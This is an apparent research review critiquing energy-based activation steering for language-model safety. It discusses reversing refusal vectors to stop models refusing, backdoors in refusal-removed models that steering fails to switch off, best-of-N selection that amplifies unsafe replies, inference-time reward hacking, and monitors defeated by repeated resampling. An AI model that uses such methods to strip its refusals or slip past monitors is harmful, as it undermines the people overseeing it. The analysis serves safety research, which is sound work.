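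ELS can also reduce harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests at the same time. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, from 67.5% to 20.7% and raised compliance with harmless requests from 94.0% to 97.6%. A fixed push towards or away from refusal would be expected to improve one and worsen the other, so this result is the best evidence that the dependence on the state matters. But on WildGuardTest, another set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate hardly changed (22.3% to 21.9%).

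The method also generalises from the medical prompts used in training to non-medical benchmarks. When Jiang and colleagues trained the energies on WildJailbreak prompts instead, compliance on ORB-H was 83.7%.

The labels are a weakness because, like the main benchmarks, they detect refusals by matching phrases. If a steered model avoids "I'm sorry" but gives a vague and useless answer, both training and testing count it as compliant. The paper's sample responses are fluent and helpful, but a judge would have to read many more to rule out such answers.

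The distinction between harmless and harmful prompts may be unreliable too. The paper's only printed example of a harmless training prompt is a request for ways to infiltrate a network and distribute patients' private data. The paper also describes refusals inconsistently. In the main text, refusing a harmful prompt is good, but the pseudocode puts every refusal in the bad set.

### What an ordinary probe would achieve

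The energy in ELS is a classifier of the model's states, not a quantity that the model itself minimises. With one bad state per good state, the contrastive loss becomes

log(1 + exp((E(h⁺) − E(h⁻))/τ)),

which is the usual logistic loss applied to a difference in scores. With more bad states, the ideal energy is the same: −τ times the log ratio of the density of good states to that of bad states, up to a constant. An ordinary classifier with the same network would learn the same log ratio, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. Its gradient should therefore steer about as well, whether or not one calls its output an energy.

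A linear probe cannot separate the good states from the bad ones, because the four combinations of prompt and response form an "exclusive or". Let x be +1 if the model represents the request as harmful and −1 if harmless, and let y be +1 if it is about to refuse and −1 if it is about to comply. The good states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the bad ones are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). If all four are equally common, the difference between the means of the good and bad states is zero.

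The curved energy E = −xy does separate them. Its downhill direction is (y, x), which at the false refusal (−1, 1) is (1, −1). A step in this direction reduces the tendency to refuse but also makes the harmless request look more harmful. Repeated small steps from (−1, 0.8) lead towards complying with a harmless request, while from (−0.8, 1) they lead towards refusing a request that now looks harmful. The energy falls in both cases, but only the first corrects the mistake. The results on ORB-H suggest that ELS usually makes the right correction, though the energy alone does not guarantee it.

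One could avoid this problem with two linear probes, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. The first would determine whether to push towards or away from refusal, and the second would supply the direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, the push would not change the first probe's harmfulness reading. AdaSteer's score on ORB-H suggests that adapting the strength alone may achieve much of the gain.

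The log ratio also does not measure how typical a state is. Jiang and colleagues treat low energy as a high probability that a state is desirable, but the loss only compares good states with bad ones. For the two round clouds described earlier, the ideal energy is linear, so descent keeps lowering it even after the state has left both clouds. A few small steps keep the state near those the model normally produces, but a long descent might not.

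Jiang and colleagues did not test any of these probes as a baseline. They did compare two versions of their own network on ORB-H, where a simpler three-layer version reached 78.4% and the full version 82.6%. That difference is larger than the gap between ELS and AdaSteer. A direct test would compare ELS with a linear probe, a pair of linear probes and a nonlinear classifier trained with the usual loss, using the same states, layers and tuning budget for each. If the nonlinear classifier matched ELS, the benefit would come from the curved boundary. If the pair of linear probes also matched it, the curved boundary would be unnecessary.

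## Where the analogy fails for safety

The designer of a Hopfield network decides where it settles by shaping its energy. It is tempting to make language models safe in the same way, by giving harmful behaviour a high energy and acceptable behaviour a low one, so that the model rolls towards acceptable behaviour by itself. This argument needs five premises:

1. The model's computation follows some energy function.
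2. Engineers can measure this energy, or a good stand-in for it.
3. Low energy means acceptable behaviour.
4. A small push has a small, predictable effect.
5. What holds on test prompts also holds in use.

If one of these is false, the landscape no longer guarantees that steering will work. Steering may still work, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Energies that the model does not follow

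Ordinary transformers do not meet the known conditions for having an energy function, and some simple attention models provably have none. Jiang and colleagues instead train a separate network to define one. But the language model's own layers do not descend that energy, so later layers can undo a steering intervention.

Steering can lower a state's energy at one layer without changing its energy at the next. Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates, the learned energy at every layer is y², and the next layer rotates every state a quarter turn anticlockwise. Steering moves a state from (3, 1), where the energy is 1, to (3, 0), where the energy is 0. The next layer then takes it to (0, 3), where the energy is 9. Without steering, the state would have gone to (−1, 3), where the energy is also 9. Steering at many layers, as Jiang and colleagues do, makes this failure less likely, but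 only experiments can show whether it is enough.

Engineers can compute the free energy of softmax and the sequence energy exactly, but neither measures whether behaviour is acceptable. A learned energy comes closer, but detecting bad states well does not guarantee steering well, or vice versa. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects single MLP neurons by what activates them and what they add to the hidden state, without using labelled examples. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers but steered about as well as trained methods.

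### Likely, typical and safe

A text with a low sequence energy is likely under the model. Even the text with the lowest energy can be both atypical, meaning unlike what the model usually writes, and unsafe, meaning that it does unacceptable harm.

Suppose that a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, using one of 1,000 equally likely wordings. The other 1% of the time it begins with "Sure", and half of those replies repeat the same well-known instructions. Each refusal then has a probability of 0.00099 and an energy of 6.92, while the instructions have a probability of 0.005 and an energy of 5.30. Ordinary sampling nearly always gives a refusal, but a search for the lowest-energy reply would find the instructions. The opening also matters in real models, where the first few tokens determine whether a reply becomes a refusal, according to *Steering Externalities* (2026).

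Typical behaviour can also be unsafe. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B, without steering, complied with 61.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. For that model, an energy that favours typical replies would favour complying with such prompts.

A learned energy function can be trained to favour safe replies, but even a network that fitted its labels perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. Jiang and colleagues detect refusals by matching phrases, so if a reply to a harmful prompt opens with "I'm sorry" and then gives the dangerous instructions, it counts as a refusal. All its hidden states are then labelled good, including those that produced the instructions.

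Even with better labels, lower energy would not guarantee better behaviour on every model. Steering Llama-2-7B raised its compliance with HarmBench's harmful prompts from 1.6% to 2.5%, or from about 8 to 13 of 512. This increase could easily be chance, but the method was meant to reduce compliance.

### Searching for low energy finds the errors

Most scoring errors do little damage unless someone searches for them. A system that chooses the best-scoring of many candidates favours those whose scores are too high, so rare errors can determine which candidate it chooses. The same is true of a learned energy, which is a learned score with the sign reversed.

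*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a common procedure in which a model writes N replies, a safety filter rejects some, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring reply from the rest. In the paper's simulation, 39% of replies are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass anyway, and the filter rejects the others. The safe replies that pass have a mean score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the unsafe replies that pass have a mean of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0. About one in a billion of these safe replies therefore scores above 2, compared with about 4% of the unsafe ones. As the number of candidates rises from one to 8,192, the chance that the procedure returns an unsafe reply rises from 2.3% to 99.96%.

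Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the filter and the reward model have arbitrarily small average errors. Whether it does depends on how often each kind of reply gets an extremely high score, which an accuracy figure does not measure.

They also tested the procedure on 714 adversarial prompts, with 256 replies per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard filtered the replies, and a separate classifier judged the chosen ones. With the Beaver reward model, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. In most of the unsafe cases, a safe reply was available but scored lower. With the Skywork reward model, the share fell to 6.8%. The filter alone therefore doesn't determine whether more search makes the chosen replies more or less safe.

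One defence is to limit how far the procedure moves from a random choice among the replies that pass. Let κ be the unsafe share of those replies. Let C be the average factor by which the procedure raises the probability of the replies it selects, so that C = 1 for a random choice. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe choice is at most

κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)),

however many candidates there are. For κ = 0.01 and C = 2, this limit is 11%. The bound prevents a small share of errors from taking over completely, but it can't bring the risk below κ by itself. In practice, a method based on it chose unsafe replies 8.7% of the time with Skywork, more than the 6.8% for simply taking the highest score.

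Optimising a score more strongly during generation can also make the output worse. In an experiment in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), stronger steering raised the average reward, but GPT-4 judged fewer than 40% of the answers to be at least as good as the unsteered model's. Capping the reward at a low value prevented this. On an energy landscape, a cap corresponds to a flat floor, where further descent gains nothing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which too much optimisation of an imperfect score must make the results worse, and gives a method for choosing how much to optimise.

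The theory of Wachi and colleagues assumes independent candidates, so it does not cover methods that adjust a state step by step, such as gradient descent on hidden states. They suspect that such methods could amplify errors more strongly, but they have not shown it. Their suspicion is plausible because a long descent can leave the region that the training data covered.

### Small changes with large effects

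How much a steering vector changes behaviour depends on its direction as well as its length. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured this by treating the negative log-probability of one chosen token, such as the "I" that often begins a refusal, as a function of the steering vector. They then looked for sharp directions, in which this function curves most strongly.

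Typically, only 1–5% of a steering vector's squared length lies along the 15 sharpest directions, but this small part can account for most of the curvature along the vector. For example, if 3% of the squared length lies along directions with a curvature of 100 and the other 97% along directions with a curvature of 1, the two parts contribute 3 and 0.97 to the total curvature. The smaller part then supplies about three quarters of it.

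Azizi and colleagues tested ordinary difference-of-means vectors that were meant to make models refuse harmful requests more often. The ranges cover several layers.

| Model | Refusals without steering | With the original vector | With the sharp part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The original vectors had the opposite of their intended effect. Removing the sharp part of a vector shortened it by less than 3% and turned it by at most about 13 degrees, but more than doubled the refusal rate on Qwen. The corrected vector outperformed the original in all 25 comparisons across three behaviours and three models.

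The exact refusal rates are less certain because they come mainly from phrase matching. For a third model, Mistral-7B, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 12% without steering, while a language model judge gave 52%. Some of the evidence about the sharp directions is also weak. Steering along them alone pushed 53–100% of inputs the wrong way, but random directions did the same to 60–86% of inputs in most tests.

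The correction also makes steering more predictable for attackers. When Azizi and colleagues reversed the vectors to stop the models refusing, the corrected vectors produced non-refusals 80% of the time on Qwen, compared with 68% for the originals. On Llama, the rates were 40% and 33%.

A push can also affect behaviour its designer did not mean to change. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering vectors partly overlap with the direction that controls refusal, and that steering consistently changes how often attacks on the model succeed. If the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction is −0.2, a push of length 10 along that vector moves the state 2 units against refusal, whatever the push was for. *Steering Externalities* found that steering for harmless purposes can move the hidden states of harmful requests towards the region typical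 of harmless ones. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines whether steering for one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds, and cites earlier work in which vectors for writing insecure code also produced harmful answers to unrelated questions.

These side effects may be partly avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses optimisation to find a direction that damages safety and removes it from the steering vector, which then preserves safety and still steers. Removing only the known refusal direction does not fully restore safety, so this repair requires measuring the damage first. An energy for the intended behaviour would not measure that damage.

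### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and only towards that task. One of the tasks is to write a response with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

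If a steering vector v only tilts the energy landscape by adding the linear term −v·h, adding more of v should produce more of the same behaviour. The linear term gives no reason to expect negative sentiment at one strength and a different task at another. The energies of two vectors also add, so steering with their sum should produce a mixture of the two behaviours, as when an image model combines a dog with a field.

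Competition between outputs can explain some surprises even if the vectors' effects on scores add linearly. Suppose that three behaviours start out equally likely. One vector targets the first behaviour and raises the three scores by 6, 0 and 4. Another targets the second and raises them by 0, 6 and 4. Each vector alone gives its target a probability of 0.88. Together they raise the scores by 6, 6 and 8, which gives the third behaviour a probability of 0.79. So Hewitt's results do not rule out every linear description. But someone who had measured only the two target behaviours could not have predicted that the third would become the most likely.

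Hewitt optimised the vectors by gradient descent to produce these effects, so the experiments show that such vectors exist but do not show that an ordinary difference of means behaves this way. To the objection that optimised vectors are unnatural, Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd too, and that optimised vectors steer better while preserving quality. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The existence of these vectors is already a safety problem, because an attacker or a steering method that searches for low energy can also optimise a vector.

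### Backdoors that test prompts miss

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that their tendency to refuse has been removed. Most come from individual uploaders, who could have added a backdoor at the same time.

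Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A steering direction built from six general questions, which Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who needs this protection would not know the trigger.

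A learned energy would face the same difficulty. Suppose every training state has y = 0, and the energy (x − 1)² separates the good states from the bad. The energy (x − 1)² + ky fits the training data equally well for any number k. If a trigger moves the state to y = 5, the data do not determine whether the energy goes up or down, or which way to push the state. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

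*Ghost Hunt* also reports that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. This may be because a multiple-choice answer needs only one token, while the damage builds up over many. If steering spoils each token independently with probability 0.002, it spoils one multiple-choice answer in 500, but at least one token in 63% of 500-token written answers. Two of the three general ability tests that Jiang and colleagues used, MMLU and ARC, are multiple-choice. The third, MATH, is a better check because it requires the model to work out an answer.

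### From one step to a whole task

A proof that one step lowers the energy applies only to the landscape at that moment. Every new token adds keys and values that later tokens can attend to, which changes how the model responds to the same steering. When the model works as an agent, it calls programs and reads their output, so much of its context comes from outside sources. A web page or a message from another person can move its hidden states further than steering does.

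Steering can lower the energy at every step and still lead to an unsafe state. Suppose that a state x starts at 0 and is safe while it is between −2 and 2, and that the energy is the squared distance from x to the minimum. At each step, the current text puts the minimum one unit above x, so the energy is 1. Steering moves x halfway to the minimum, which lowers the energy to 0.25. New text then moves the minimum to one unit above the new x. The energy falls each time steering moves x, but after five steps x is 2.5, which is outside the safe range.

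Harm can also depend on a combination of actions. An agent may copy customer records into a shared folder and later make that folder public so that a colleague can read a report. Either action could be acceptable on its own, but together they expose the customer records. An energy computed from one hidden state at a time could reflect this harm only if the state at the second action still contained enough information about the first.

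The descent proof of Jiang and colleagues covers a single steering step on one hidden state. A guarantee for a whole task would need a limit on how much new text can raise the energy, a proof that steering lowers the energy by at least as much before the next text arrives, and one definition of safe states that stays valid throughout.

### What the replies leave unproved

Recalculating the energy during inference, as Jiang and colleagues do at every token, can help energy steering if the energy remains accurate for states that arise late in a long task. Recalculation does not prove that the energy will remain accurate, and in the example with the moving minimum, recalculating at every step did not prevent the drift.

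Another answer is to use the energy as a monitor, which reads the hidden states and raises an alarm without changing them. A monitor does not require the model to descend the energy, and it does not search for states with misleadingly low energy. Demand for this general kind of monitor is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team is prioritizing methods that inspect activations, partly because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

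A monitor still has to recognise harmful states that were not in its training data, including those that a backdoor produces. Safety also depends on what the system does after an alarm. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful replies, and every reply the model gives to a certain request is harmful. If the system refuses at the first alarm, it delivers a harmful reply 1% of the time. If it keeps generating replies until one passes, it always delivers a harmful one eventually, after 100 attempts on average, because only replies that the monitor misses can pass.

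Building models with a known energy, such as NRGPT or CRAM, would answer the objection that ordinary transformers don't follow one. Engineers could calculate the energy exactly and, under the right conditions, prove that it falls. They would still have to show that low energy means acceptable behaviour, because if the energy has the wrong minima, a proof of descent only shows that the model will reach them. This is possible for CRAM on Sudoku, which has a few known rules, but there is no comparable list of rules for harm in ordinary language.

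The remaining option is to check outcomes directly, by running the code, reading the full answer, or confirming that the folder is still private. Hewitt similarly recommends strong evaluations over reliance on a theory of how models represent concepts. Outcome checks work whether or not an energy function exists, and they can cover a whole task. But they can't show how a model will respond to an untested trigger, and a check made after an irreversible action is too late to prevent it.

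Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model can do badly on a test of that knowledge and still contain it.
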